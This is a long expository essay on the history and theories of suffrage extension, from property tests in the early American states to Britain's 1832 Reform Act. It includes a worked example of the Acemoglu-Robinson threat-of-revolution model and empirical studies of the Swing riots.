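# How the Right to Vote Was Extended: Property, Sex, Race, Age and Residence, 1776–2026

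## The right to vote and the rival explanations of how it spread

The right to vote, also called the franchise or suffrage, is the legal right to take part in public elections. In 1776 the few places that held elections let only a small part of their people vote, mostly men who owned property. Today nearly every adult citizen of nearly every country has the right to vote, at least on paper, and some countries also let sixteen-year-olds, resident foreigners or citizens who have moved abroad vote. Parliaments, constitutional conventions, conquerors and referendum voters made these changes in hundreds of separate decisions. Scholars still disagree about why, with some crediting moral argument and others fear of revolt, party calculation, war or foreign example.

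A few terms recur in that argument. Manhood suffrage is the vote for all adult men, with no property, tax or schooling requirement. Universal suffrage is the vote for all adult citizens, whatever their sex, race or wealth. Disfranchisement is taking the vote away from people who had it, by law or by obstruction. Insiders already vote or hold office, and outsiders do not yet have the vote.

### What a franchise rule does

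Franchise rules use tests to decide who in a place may vote. A property qualification admits only owners or occupiers of property of a set value, and a taxpayer qualification admits only people who pay certain taxes. Other tests concern the person: sex, race, age, the ability to read, citizenship, and how long someone has lived in the district. *Conquered or Granted?* (Przeworski 2009), a worldwide study of suffrage rules, also records some more unusual tests. France's constitution of 1795 required a direct tax payment or service in at least one military campaign, and it excluded domestic servants and bankrupts whatever they paid. Counting each year in each country separately, the study found rules against voting by soldiers in 1,003 country-years, by priests or nuns in 583, and by supporters of particular parties or ideologies in 239.

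Most countries applied several tests at once, so a person could pass one and fail another. A Victorian widow who rented a substantial house in an English town met the property test but had no vote for Parliament, because the authorities did not accept women as parliamentary electors until 1918 (Surrey History Centre, *The parliamentary franchise before 1918*).

When the right to vote depends on a sum of money, changes in prices can also change who qualifies without any change in the law. Imperial Brazil required an annual income of 100 milreis in 1824 and 200 from 1846, but inflation soon made the figure so small that even servants earned enough. In British towns after 1832, the main qualification was occupying a property worth £10 a year in rent. Spychal (2026), in *How many people could vote in the UK*, found that at the 1847 election this rule put at most 9% of men on the register in Stoke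 and 25% in Lambeth, because London rents were higher. Where older, looser qualifications survived, as in the Yorkshire borough of Beverley, more than half of men may have had the vote, compared with one in fifty in the Irish county of Mayo.

Britain is the best place to see the scale of the change, because it kept registers of voters and extended the vote in steps. In *Democratizing from Within*, Basu, Boix and colleagues (2022) estimated the share of men who could vote. They took the number of registered voters, subtracted the men who held votes in more than one place, and divided by the number of men over 20 in the census.

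| Reform | Share of adult men with the vote just before | Share under the new law |
|---|---|---|
| 1832 | 11.8% | 17.4% |
| 1867 | 17.6% | 33% |
| 1884 | 35% | about 55% |
| 1918 | 60.9% | practically all |

The share roughly doubled with each generation. It also changed between reforms, rising from 17.4% in 1832 to 19.4% by 1839 and then falling to 17.5% by 1861, as wages and population grew at different rates in different classes. The figures are a little high for the United Kingdom as a whole. Basu and colleagues checked theirs against the registers of England and Wales, whereas Spychal's count includes Ireland, where at most 7.5% of men could vote in 1847. He puts the figure for the whole kingdom that year at about 15%. The table excludes women, who had no parliamentary vote until 1918, when most of those over thirty gained it. The rest gained it in 1928.

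### Why would anyone agree to it?

The people who change the rules on who can vote usually hold office because of the old rules. Each new voter makes every existing vote count for less, and the new voters may want different things from the existing ones. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, call it a major puzzle that a powerful elite would dilute its own political base and risk its economic privileges. There is little to explain where a revolution throws the elite out. Lizzeri and Persico, in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*, point out that England is harder to explain because the vote spread there by statute and with little open violence.

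Extending the vote had material as well as political stakes. British taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927. Over the same period, the electorate grew from a third of men to practically all men and most women over thirty, and the state began to pay for schools, pensions and health insurance. Przeworski objects to reading such figures as proof that the vote caused the spending, since one event can follow another without being caused by it. Still, the property owners who decided whether to extend the vote expected it to have roughly this effect.

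Insiders did not always decide whether to extend the vote. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, found that a conqueror or colonial power imposed women's suffrage in 28% of the countries that have adopted it. In the largest group, 44%, women gained the vote gradually, after some men already had it, so male voters or the politicians they had elected had to consent.

### Five explanations

Reformers themselves tended to credit moral persuasion, saying that insiders came to see the exclusion as unjust and ended it. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, call this the "Enlightenment view" and reject it for the poorer classes, mainly because of timing. Educated Europeans had been reading Rousseau and Paine since the early nineteenth century at the latest, yet the elites of Sweden and Germany acted on those ideas much later than the elites of France and Britain.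 Britain's own delay also supports their argument, since the first reform came 56 years after John Wilkes argued for a wider franchise in the House of Commons on 21 March 1776, in a speech that Eagles describes in *A public phenomenon impossible to explain*. Acemoglu and Robinson make an exception for women, whose votes they thought would do little to move money from rich to poor, and whose enfranchisement in Britain they attribute mostly to changed attitudes. Their timing argument works well against the idea that elites were persuaded as soon as they read the case for reform, but less well against the idea that people gradually changed their view of who counts as a responsible member of the nation. *Redefining the Nation* defends a version of that second idea, arguing that ideas of political community themselves shape changes to the franchise.

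Acemoglu and Robinson prefer a rival explanation, the threat-of-revolution theory, in which elites extend the vote to prevent an uprising that would leave them worse off. Handing out money or bread would be cheaper, but the poor have no reason to trust that the handouts will continue once the danger has passed, whereas a vote lets them defend their share themselves. This is an example of a commitment problem, in which a promise is hard to believe because the promiser will later be free to break it. The theory fits extensions to large, poor and angry groups, but it fits much less well where the outsiders were few, peaceful or unable to seize anything.

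The party-advantage theory holds that politicians extend the vote to people they expect to support them at the next election. Basu and colleagues estimate that from the 1840s to the 1910s, other things equal, Liberal members of Parliament wanted the share of adult men who could vote to be more than 50 percentage points higher than Conservatives did. This gap fits the theory, since poorer voters were more likely to vote Liberal. But it does not establish motive on its own, because sincere believers in a wide franchise would also have joined the Liberals. Even a party that expects to gain has reason to go slowly, since new voters may demand policies that drive away its existing supporters, or may prefer a third party further to the left. Teele finds that the same electoral logic applied to the gradual enfranchisement of women, which politicians backed when they faced real competition and thought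 women would, on average, support their party.

The war-bargain theory holds that governments extended the vote because they needed soldiers and munitions workers. A government that asks people to die for it or work double shifts has to offer something in return, and the vote costs the treasury nothing immediately. In statistical studies, Aidt and Jensen find some evidence that war triggered reforms in Europe, but Przeworski, using worldwide data, finds that the size of the army "never matters".

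Diffusion, finally, is the spread of a reform from country to country through example, activism, international norms or imposition. Its importance seems to vary by group. In *Woman Suffrage and the Left*, DuBois contrasts manhood suffrage, which advanced erratically and with limited links between countries, with the campaign for women's votes, which was consciously international from early on. Reductions in the voting age also seem to have spread this way, since Przeworski found them much more likely when more countries already had universal suffrage.

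### Telling the explanations apart

The date of a reform is weak evidence of its cause, because several possible causes were usually present at once. The British vote for all men is an example. Parliament brought in conscription in January 1916, and within the year a parliamentary conference was at work on the franchise. The decisive votes came between March and June 1917. That spring British unions struck repeatedly, the tsar had just fallen, and the Kaiser, facing strikes of his own, promised democratic elections in Prussia after the war. The timing fits a bargain over war service, fear of revolution and the influence of foreign example equally well. The moral case for manhood suffrage was by then well over a century old, but it may still have had some influence in 1917.

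Better evidence comes from looking for cases that each explanation rules out. If elites extended the vote to prevent revolt, they should have done so when they feared one and refused when they did not. If politicians were seeking votes, they should have split according to which party expected to win the new voters. If the vote was exchanged for service in war, the people who served should have gained it before those who did not. If reform spread from country to country, it should have reached places where nothing at home had changed. Persuasion is the hardest to detect. The clearest sign would be insiders who changed sides while their interests stayed the same, or who voted against those interests, but even then somebody can usually suggest a hidden interest.

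Failed reforms matter here as much as successful ones. Basu and colleagues complain that most studies of Britain look for the causes of a single act that passed, and so miss cases where the same causes were present but no reform followed. Hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions for manhood suffrage around 1840, and the Commons rejected them. In 1884 a large extension passed without much popular pressure, though Acemoglu and Robinson, drawing on other historians, think disorder played some part. Anyone who studied only the 1832 reform, which came amid riots, would be too confident that fear of unrest explains why the vote was extended.

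Fear of revolution leaves no direct record, so Aidt and Jensen used revolutions in other countries as a stand-in. A nearby uprising alarms the local elite and encourages the discontented, but local politics did not cause it. Across Europe from 1820 to 1938, one more revolutionary event abroad went with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries, and with 75% higher odds of a suffrage reform. Countries already likely to reform might happen to have had more turbulent neighbours. But Aidt and Jensen calculate that such unmeasured differences would have to be 2.5 to 5.9 times as powerful as everything they measured to account for the whole result, which they consider highly implausible. A causal reading also requires that foreign revolutions affected suffrage only by raising the expected chance of one at home. That seems to me the weakest assumption,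 because revolutions also spread ideas.

Basu and colleagues instead used votes in the House of Commons. From 300 divisions on the franchise between 1830 and 1918, they picked 34 in which members had little reason to vote tactically, and calculated what share of men each proposal would have enfranchised. In July 1839, for example, 19.4% of men could vote, and a petition for manhood suffrage sought the vote for practically all of them. They infer that a member who supported it preferred a share above the midpoint, 59.2%. They combine such votes to estimate each member's preferred size of electorate. Only 217 of 4,077 members ever voted inconsistently on these key divisions. Members' records predict their votes much less well in 1917 than before the war, which suggests that the war changed members' preferences. Basu and colleagues concede that the method cannot separate belief from calculation,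 because a member's preferred electorate may partly reflect his party and his seat.

### Four questions, and a warning

A single theory is unlikely to explain every case. *Democratization and the Franchise*, a review article, finds that most theories of why elites extend the vote do not explain its later extension to women, minorities and the poor. Four questions make it possible to compare cases without first choosing a theory.

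1. Who had the power to decide? Often it was not simply a majority. Basu and colleagues find that Liberal leaders, who controlled the parliamentary agenda, held back further reform even when most members favoured it. In the United States much of the decision lay with the states, so that, as McConnaughy (2013), in *Bringing Politics Back In*, remarks, the country has never had a single answer to who can vote.
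2. What did the deciders stand to gain or lose? Seats and taxes belong here, and so does the cost of keeping people out, which rises when the excluded organise.
3. What leverage did the outsiders have? Leverage is what they could do to the insiders, or withhold from them: revolt, labour, military service, future votes.
4. What argument changed minds? Arguments for exclusion often had a weak point that outsiders could press. Defenders of property tests held that property was evidence of reason. Condorcet, who accepted such tests, replied in 1785 that women shared the quality of being "reasonable and sensible" with men, so their sex was no ground for refusing them the vote.

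People who have the vote can lose it. Some women voted in New Jersey from 1776 until 1807, when the state stopped them. France brought in manhood suffrage after the revolution of 1848, and in 1850 a new law took the vote from 2.8 million men. The historian Alexander Keyssar writes of "huge reversals" in the long struggle of Black Americans. The main theories mostly leave out such cases. Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that insiders cannot take the vote back, because excluding people becomes difficult once parties have formed, although their own history includes the French law of 1850. Przeworski left contractions of the suffrage out of his worldwide test for lack of space, and remarked that explaining them would need a different theory and different data.

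## Property and tax tests in the American states, 1776–1860

In 1776 all thirteen colonies that broke away from Britain tied the vote to property. In seven, a man had to own land of a set acreage or value. In the other six he could qualify with other property instead, or in South Carolina by paying a tax. Keyssar estimates in *Voting Rights in Early America* that probably less than 60% of white men qualified. The share ranged from 70 or 80% in some new settlements, where land was cheap, to 40 or 50% in cities such as Philadelphia and Boston. By 1860 almost every white man born in the country could vote, and in most states he had to show only that he had lived there long enough. Over the same period more states barred Black men from voting, rising from three of thirteen in 1790 to twenty-five of thirty-one in 1855.

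### The case for the freehold

The rule that only freeholders, people who owned land outright or held it for life, should vote came from England. Its defenders argued that landowners had a lasting stake in the community and its taxes. Engerman and Sokoloff (2005), in *The Evolution of Suffrage Institutions in the New World*, compare this to a company in which only the shareholders vote, which helps explain why landowners could often vote in places where they did not live. Defenders also argued that a man who relied on a landlord or employer for his living would vote as that person told him. This worry had some basis, since voters in six colonies declared their choice aloud in front of officials, but advocates of paper ballots replied that secrecy would solve the problem without excluding anyone.

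In May 1776 John Adams defended property tests in a letter to James Sullivan, a Massachusetts lawyer who wanted a wider vote. Sullivan had argued that criminal laws apply to beggar and prince alike, so everyone old enough to answer for himself should share in making them, while votes on taxes should be weighted by wealth. He thought the existing rule absurd because a man with an estate of £40 a year had no more say than one with 40 shillings, and a man with 39 shillings had none.

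Adams agreed that consent was the only moral foundation of government, but he asked why, if consent required every man to vote, women and children should not vote too. People excluded them because they depended on others and knew little of public business, and he thought the same was true of the poor: "very few Men, who have no Property, have any Judgment of their own." He argued that the law could set a property requirement just as it set a voting age of twenty-one, which excluded men only a few days younger. He warned that if the qualifications were changed, women, boys of twelve and penniless men would all demand a vote.

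By Adams's reasoning, anyone who came to trust the judgement of poor men would also have to reconsider excluding women. His argument assumed that men without land had no will of their own, a claim that was weakest where land was cheap and workers were scarce. Adams wanted land to be easy to acquire, so that ordinary people would own most of it and gain power as a result.

### From land to taxes to residence

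The Revolution loosened these rules but did not overturn them. Eight of the thirteen states made substantial changes, mostly by adding other ways to qualify. Only Pennsylvania dropped its wealth test, which it replaced with a requirement to have paid taxes.

The taxpayer test became the usual step between a property test and no economic test. It kept the idea that voters should help fund the government, but it admitted tenants and craftsmen who owned no land. Legislators then lowered the tax required, often to a token dollar or two. Georgia replaced its property test with a tax test in 1789 and dropped the tax test in 1798.

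Vermont, which had set itself up as a separate state in 1777, joined the Union in 1791 under a 1786 constitution that had no property or tax test. Kentucky also entered without either test in 1792, as did Indiana, Illinois, Alabama and Missouri between 1816 and 1821. Missouri's convention rejected even a modest tax requirement by a wide margin. Tennessee had a freehold rule from 1796, but it exempted men with six months' residence. Louisiana was the only new state with a test that kept out many white men, a tax requirement that lasted from 1812 to 1845.

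Keyssar, in *State Voting Qualifications, 1776-1855*, gives the count of states decade by decade.

| Year | States in the Union | States with a property test | States that barred Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| 1800 | 16 | 10 | 5 |
| 1810 | 17 | 9 | 8 |
| 1820 | 23 | 9 | 14 |
| 1830 | 24 | 8 | 15 |
| 1840 | 26 | 7 | 20 |
| 1850 | 31 | 4 | 25 |
| 1855 | 31 | 3 | 25 |

The property column overstates how many white men the tests still kept out. Of the seven states counted in 1840, Connecticut and New Jersey accepted a tax payment in place of property, South Carolina accepted residence, and New York applied its test only to Black men. Lack of property alone still kept white men from voting only in Virginia, Rhode Island and North Carolina.

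### The New York convention of 1821

Under New York's constitution of 1777, a man with a freehold worth £20, or a tenancy worth 40 shillings a year, could vote for the assembly, but he needed a freehold worth £100 to vote for the senate or the governor. By 1821 people reckoned the £100 as $250. The delegates who met that year to revise the constitution quickly agreed to open the assembly vote, so the dispute was over the senate vote. Ambrose Spencer, the chief justice, moved to reserve the senate vote for men with a $250 interest in land.

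James Kent, the state's chancellor and one of its most senior judges, spoke for the motion. He saw a tendency "in the poor to covet and to share the plunder of the rich", and he predicted that New York City, which had grown from 21,000 people in 1773 to 123,000 in 1820, would one day govern the state. He also predicted that a manufacturer with a hundred dependent workers would outvote the small farmers around him. These two fears are hard to reconcile, because workers who vote as their employer tells them are unlikely to plunder him. Kent also warned that nobody could undo the change: "There is no retrograde step in the rear of democracy."

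Peter Livingston answered by pointing to the militia, in which ordinary men had fought two wars against Britain. The poor soldier, he said, was a man "to whom you allow the privilege to fight, but not to vote". David Buel attacked the test itself, under which a man who held a $250 plot for his lifetime could vote for the senate but a farmer with a 999-year lease on a far more valuable farm could not. He also noted that even supporters of the motion admitted that the assembly had guarded landed property as well as the senate had.

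Delegates to New York's 1821 convention rejected a property test by 100 votes to 19, according to Galie's *The 1821 Constitutional Convention and the Constitutionalization of Racial Discrimination*. The new rules let a white man vote if he paid tax, served in the militia or as a fireman, or worked on the public roads. Five years later the state dropped those conditions too.

### The last freehold states

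Virginia's convention of 1829–30, whose members included the former presidents James Madison and James Monroe and Chief Justice John Marshall, kept a strict property test that lasted until 1850. The test visibly reduced turnout. In the presidential election of 1840, 55% of Virginia's adult white men voted, compared with 83% in neighbouring North Carolina, where the freehold rule applied only to state senate elections. North Carolina was the last state to lift such a rule from white men, in 1854 according to Keyssar's tables and in 1856 according to Engerman and Sokoloff's.

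Rhode Island was the one state where the dispute turned into armed conflict. It still had its royal charter of 1663 and a colonial freehold rule, although many of its people now worked in textile mills and owned no land. In 1841 reformers led by Thomas Dorr, a lawyer, gave up on the legislature. They called a convention of their own, wrote a constitution that gave the vote to white men without a freehold test, and held a referendum on it, which the state government refused to recognise. By the spring of 1842 two men claimed to be governor. In May Dorr's followers tried and failed to seize the arsenal in Providence, and the rebellion collapsed within weeks. The state government then produced its own constitution, which exempted native-born citizens from the property test but kept it for immigrants.

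This is the best American case for the threat-of-revolution theory, since the concession followed the uprising by a few months. The case is imperfect because the government conceded after it had defeated the uprising, and it kept excluding many of the immigrant workers whom property owners had most reason to fear. In every other state the change came without violence.

### Parties, soldiers and settlers

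Keyssar credits a combination of democratic ideals, economic and military needs, a changing social structure in which more men owned no land, and competition between parties. There is evidence for each. South Carolina extended the vote to more men in 1810, when people there expected war with Britain and some argued that militiamen should be able to vote. In 1818 Connecticut accepted militia service as a qualification for voting. New York's reformers of 1821 belonged to a party that hoped to govern with the support of the men it gave the vote to.

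None of these causes explains reform in every state. Engerman and Sokoloff note that in Georgia, Maryland and South Carolina support for reform did not follow party lines closely. Growing numbers of landless men added to the pressure for reform but also made it more alarming to property owners, which is how Keyssar explains the resistance in Rhode Island. A list of causes this long can fit almost any outcome, so it is little help in predicting which state would reform first.

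Engerman and Sokoloff predict that frontier states, which had plenty of land but were short of labour, would extend the vote first to attract migrants. Landowners there gained from migration through cheaper labour, higher land prices and more tax revenue. These states offered the vote along with cheap land and public services, and once some did so, their neighbours felt pressure to match them. As predicted, new states led, and among the old ones thinly settled New Hampshire and Georgia were the first to drop economic tests altogether. Settlers in the new states chose broader rules when they wrote their state constitutions, without pressure from Congress, which itself required a freehold to vote in the western territories until 1811.

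The clearest sign that states used the vote to recruit settlers is their treatment of immigrants. Wisconsin in 1848 and Michigan in 1850 gave the vote to immigrants who had only declared that they intended to become citizens, and Michigan told its immigration commissioner to spend half his time in Stuttgart. But these changes came more than half a century after Kentucky's first constitution, and they concerned citizenship rather than property. For the earlier states, Engerman and Sokoloff mostly infer the motive from the result.

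Other explanations fit the same pattern. The historian Chilton Williamson suggested that frontier land titles were too new and uncertain to support a freehold test. Engerman and Sokoloff acknowledge that frontier society was also more equal, which made any wealth requirement look arbitrary, and their evidence cannot separate this effect from the wish to attract settlers. The old states are even harder for them to explain. Virginia lost many people to the West, which by their reasoning should have made it an early reformer, but it was among the last.

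### A vote for white men

New Jersey's constitution of 1776 gave the vote to anyone with £50 of property and a year's residence, without mentioning sex or race. Black men and women with enough property could therefore vote. McConnaughy notes that the women who qualified were mostly widows, since a wife's property generally belonged to her husband. In 1807 the legislature limited the vote to white men and let taxpayers among them qualify without the £50.

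States commonly paired a ban on Black men voting with looser economic tests for other voters. Liebman, in *The Quest for Black Voting Rights in New York State*, lists Connecticut, Maryland, New Jersey and Pennsylvania as states that had allowed Black men to vote and then stopped. All four eased their economic tests at about the time they imposed the ban.

New York's convention of 1821 was closely divided over whether to exclude Black men from voting. Its first suffrage committee proposed limiting the vote to white men, but on 20 September the delegates struck out the word "white" by 63 to 59. Nine days later they sent the question to a new committee, which returned with a compromise. A Black man could vote if he had lived in the state for three years, where a white man needed one, and owned a freehold worth $250 clear of debt. This was the old property requirement for senate voters, which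 the delegates had just abolished for white men, and it was five times what a Black freeholder had previously needed to vote for the assembly. A motion to remove the special rule failed by 33 to 71. In 1825 only 298 of nearly 6,000 free Black adults in the state met its requirements, and the rule remained until the Fifteenth Amendment outlawed racial tests in 1870.

Galie suspects that party advantage mattered more than the delegates' speeches about character. Black New Yorkers tended to vote for the Federalists, the party they associated with emancipation. The Bucktails, a rival Republican faction, controlled the convention and stood to gain by keeping them from voting. The argument from military service also helped to exclude them, because the federal government kept Black men out of the militia. Erastus Root, a leading Bucktail, knew this and intended his militia qualification to deny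 them the vote.

Bateman, in *Disenfranchising Democracy*, finds that across the country the strongest supporters of ending property tests were also the strongest supporters of taking the vote from Black men. Bateman argues that political coalitions chose to combine the two. A coalition that wants to stay in power tries to redefine "the people" in whose name it governs, and it can do so by admitting some groups and expelling others. Other scholars have called the combination inevitable, arguing that white workers were committed to white supremacy or that white men could see themselves as equals only by excluding others.

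The 63–59 vote supports him, and so does Massachusetts, which dropped its property test in 1821 without barring Black voters. Rhode Island reversed the usual alignment. Dorr's constitution gave the vote only to white men, Black men in Providence joined the militia that suppressed his rebellion, and the victors' constitution let Black men vote. Engerman and Sokoloff offer a simpler explanation for the timing. In their account, property tests had already kept most Black people from voting, so lawmakers who removed the tests wrote the exclusion into law. That helps explain New York but not Iowa or Wisconsin, which barred Black voters despite having very few Black residents.

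### Who decided, and what persuaded them

Legislators and convention delegates decided, state by state, who could vote, and they answered mainly to people who already could. In New York, 68 of the 126 delegates were farmers, who had less to fear from poorer neighbours than the owners of great estates did. The main risk to them was higher taxes, mostly to pay for schools. By 1850 nearly every northern state had laws to encourage free schools funded by local taxes, usually over the opposition of the wealthy. Engerman and Sokoloff attribute these laws partly to the wider vote, though the evidence is mainly that the laws came after it.

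White men without land had leverage because they could move west, they made up much of the militia, and parties wanted their support. Black New Yorkers had votes, but they had cast them for a declining party, which made them a target for its rivals.

The example of other states seems to have been the most influential argument. Buel told the New York convention that only four of the twenty-four states still required a freehold for any election, while twelve required only residence. Nathan Sanford, in *Arguments for Expanding Male Voting Rights*, asked what harm had come to the states where every man voted, and named Ohio and Pennsylvania. He was exaggerating, since both still had tax tests. But Kent had the harder task of showing that a wide vote ends in ruin, and he took his warnings from Paris, England and the failed republics of Europe, not from any American state that had tried it.

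## Britain's Reform Act of 1832 and the fear of revolution

Most American states dropped their property tests without violence, but Britain's first reform came after two years of riots and a crisis in which the king's choice for prime minister could not form a government. Acemoglu and Robinson made the reform a leading example of their theory that elites give up some power to prevent a revolution, and several teams of economists have since used it to test that theory.

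In 1830 the rules for electing the House of Commons had barely changed in nearly two centuries. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) gives estimates of the English electorate that range from 344,000 to 450,000 men, in a population of about 14 million. Apart from Liverpool, none of the big industrial cities outside London had its own member. Dunwich, a Suffolk port, still elected two, although the sea had washed away all but one of its eight parishes and only about 33 men could vote there. In such "rotten boroughs" a local landowner usually chose the members.

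### The bill's passage

The Tories had held power since 1807 and had opposed every attempt at reform. In November 1830 they could not agree on a new prime minister, and the Whigs took office under Earl Grey. The Whig leaders were mostly great landowners too, but for years they had wanted to give votes to "respectable" men of property and seats to the new cities, both on principle and because they expected these voters to support them. They came to power during the Swing riots, in which farm labourers broke threshing machines and burned ricks across much of rural England.

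In his first speech to the House of Lords as prime minister, on 22 November, Grey said, "The principle of my reform is, to prevent the necessity for revolution." On 1 March 1831 his colleague Lord John Russell introduced a bill to abolish many small boroughs and give their seats to the industrial towns and the counties. It would give the vote in every remaining borough to men who occupied property worth £10 a year.

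On 23 March the Commons approved the bill in principle by 302 votes to 301. The government then lost a vote on a detail, and Grey asked the king, William IV, for a new election. The election, held between April and June, was in effect a referendum on reform, and many Tories who opposed the bill lost their seats. In July the new House backed a second version of the bill by 367 to 231.

The Lords rejected that version on 7 October by 41 votes, and riots followed. Russell introduced a third bill in December. In April 1832 it survived its first major vote in the Lords by nine votes, after the king had agreed to create new reforming peers if Grey needed them. But on 7 May the Lords carried a Tory amendment against the government. Grey asked for the new peers, the king refused, and Grey resigned. The Duke of Wellington, a Tory, tried to form a government and failed, while unrest spread through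 the industrial towns of the Midlands and the North. This crisis became known as the "Days of May". The king gave way and promised Grey the new peers, and the Tory lords let the bill pass rather than lose their majority in the House. It became law on 7 June.

Acemoglu and Robinson quote Grey's sentence about revolution as evidence that he extended the vote to avoid an uprising. Osborne (2017), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, traced the quotation to its sources and found that Acemoglu and Robinson had combined two statements made on different occasions. He also thinks they misread it. On Osborne's reading, Grey used "revolution" to mean a wholesale change in the electoral system, including universal suffrage, and was arguing that a modest bill would satisfy the public and make the larger change unnecessary. The context partly supports this reading, because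 Grey had just said that people who would reject a moderate reform "expect revolution and not reform". But in the same passage Grey also warns of "violent disturbance" and calls what he wants to prevent "the greatest of all possible political evils", which is strong language for a wider franchise. He may not have separated the two meanings as sharply as Osborne does. We cannot tell from the passage how much the riots influenced him.

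### Why money is not enough

Acemoglu and Robinson use a model to show why an elite that fears revolution cannot simply pay people to go home. In the model, a rich minority rules a poor majority over a series of periods.

1. Everyone learns whether the poor are organised enough to revolt. The chance that they are is *q*, and it is the same every period.
2. The rich decide whether to give the poor the vote. If they refuse, they set a tax and share the proceeds equally among everyone.
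3. The poor decide whether to revolt. A revolt always succeeds when they are organised, but it destroys part of the country's wealth and leaves the rich with nothing.
4. If the poor have the vote and have not revolted, they set the tax, in that period and in every later one.

When the rich face no threat of revolution, they have no reason to pay anything, so they set the tax at zero. The poor know this, so money paid under threat is worth only that year's money to them, plus whatever they can expect the next time they pose a threat. Extending the vote solves this commitment problem by giving the decision about taxes to the people who benefit from them.

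Suppose, for example, that 80% of people are poor and own 1 unit of wealth each, while the rest own 16 each, so that the average is 4. Each unit earns 1 a period in the market, or 0.8 if its owner uses it at home, where it can't be taxed. The highest workable tax rate is therefore 20%, because at any higher rate everyone would withdraw from the market. People value income next period at 0.9 of income now, so a steady income is worth ten times its amount per period. A revolution leaves 30% of the country's wealth intact.

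| Outcome | Poor person's income each period | Lifetime value to a poor person | Lifetime value to a rich person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax and no revolt | 1 | 10 | 160 |
| Revolution | 1.5 | 15 | 0 |
| Democracy, with a 20% tax | 1.6 | 16 | 136 |
| 20% tax only when the poor can revolt | 1.6 or 1 | 16 − 5.4(1 − *q*) | 136 + 21.6(1 − *q*) |

The last row matters most for the argument. Temporary payments give a poor person 1.6 now, the same as democracy. In each later period there is a chance of 1 − *q* that the threat has gone, in which case the poor person gets 1 instead of 1.6. Losing 0.6 in every future period would be worth 5.4 today, so the expected loss is 5.4 times 1 − *q*.

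The poor accept payments only if these are worth at least 15, which is what they would get from a revolution. That requires *q*, the chance that a threat arises in a given period, to be above about 0.81. If a threat arises in only one period out of five, payments are worth 11.7 and the poor would revolt. The rich would rather keep power, but they extend the vote because that leaves them with 136, while a revolution would leave them with nothing.

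The result depends heavily on inequality. If the rich owned only nine times as much as the poor, a revolution would be worth 9.75, less than doing nothing, so nobody would revolt. If they owned twenty times as much, a revolution would be worth 18 and democracy 17.6, so even the vote would not prevent one. With the other numbers unchanged, the vote prevents a revolution only when the rich own roughly ten to nineteen times as much as the poor.

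The cut-off at 0.81 is also too sharp. Acemoglu and Robinson later issued a "Correction" to the proposition that states it, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) is a published comment on that correction. The example shows a gap in the original reasoning. If the poor expect to get the vote the next time they are able to revolt, and *q* is above about 0.31, they will take money now and wait, so the rich will offer money and withhold the vote. But if the rich always do this, the poor stop expecting the vote, and they revolt unless *q* is above 0.81. Between those two values, neither always conceding the vote nor always offering money is stable. Instead, the rich choose at random between the two, and the poor sometimes respond to money with a revolt. When *q* is 0.5, the rich concede the vote about 38% of the time. That chance falls gradually to zero as *q* approaches 0.81, so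 more frequent threats still make the vote less likely.

### Germany, Russia and the use of troops

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory implies that a permanent threat of revolution does not bring the vote. If poor people can revolt every year, they can punish the elite for breaking a promise of welfare. They can therefore believe the promise, and the elite can keep power by paying for welfare. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain Germany. In the late nineteenth century, it had the largest left-wing party in Europe and a strong labour movement, while Britain and France had weak unions and no strong socialist party. Yet Britain and France extended the vote, and Germany built a welfare state. Germany became a democracy only in 1919, after defeat in war had brought a much more severe threat of revolution.

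The German case fits the model less well than it first appears to because, as Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge, all German men over 25 could vote for the national parliament after 1870. But that parliament could not appoint ministers, landlords controlled much of the rural vote, and Prussia, the largest state, gave richer men's votes more weight in its own elections. German workers mainly lacked power rather than votes, a distinction the model does not make.

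A better test comes from Russia, where the tsar's government created local assemblies in the 1860s and gave peasants a larger share of the seats in some districts than in others. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) compared those shares with the number of peasant disturbances in the previous decade. Districts with more frequent unrest got less representation, as the model predicts and many rival theories do not. But later redistribution did not fit the commitment mechanism, which is awkward because the model uses that mechanism to explain why districts with more unrest would get less representation.

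The original model also gives the rich no option of using force. Aidt and Jensen add one, and in their version the elite extends the vote only when repression would cost each member more than democracy. In the worked example, democracy costs a rich person 24 (160 minus 136), so a rich person would choose repression if it cost less than that. Britain's rulers had often chosen repression. In the two decades before the Act they faced machine-breaking from 1811 to 1816, riots at Spa Fields in London in 1816, and the Peterloo meeting in Manchester in 1819, where cavalry charged a crowd that had come to hear speeches on reform. None of these led to any extension of the vote, and the Whigs themselves put down the Swing riots by force, with the Tories' tacit support.

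Fear alone cannot explain why 1832 differed from 1819. *Channeling the "Restless Spirit of Innovation"* (2011) starts from the fact that earlier revolts had united the elite instead of dividing it, and argues that the elite failed to unite in the early 1830s because of a long run of earlier reforms to the state. A simpler difference is that the party in office in 1831 had wanted limited reform for years, while the government of 1819 opposed any reform.

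### Did the riots change votes?

Aidt and Franck's 2015 study found that English constituencies with more Swing riots nearby moved further towards reform in the election of 1831. The riots peaked between that election and the previous one, in the summer of 1830. Using a list of 2,818 riots, Aidt and Franck counted those within 10 kilometres of each constituency. They compared this count with the share of seats won there in 1831 by the Whigs and the Radicals, a small group of members who wanted all men to vote, allowing for the share those parties had won in 1830. On the simplest estimates, the riots account for about half of the rise in the average share of seats going to Whigs and Radicals.

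Riots might have broken out in places that were already turning towards reform for some other reason. Aidt and Franck therefore estimated the effect of the riots using the time it took in 1830 to travel by road from Sevenoaks in Kent, near where the first three riots took place on 3 August. The riots spread along the roads as labourers saw others rioting, so constituencies a short journey from Sevenoaks had more of them, whatever their voters' politics. The effect came out two to five times as large when Aidt and Franck used only the variation in riots that journey time predicts, and when they matched similar constituencies with each other. That is enough to explain the whole Whig gain. As a check, they found no link between the riots and the result of the 1830 election, which came before most of them.

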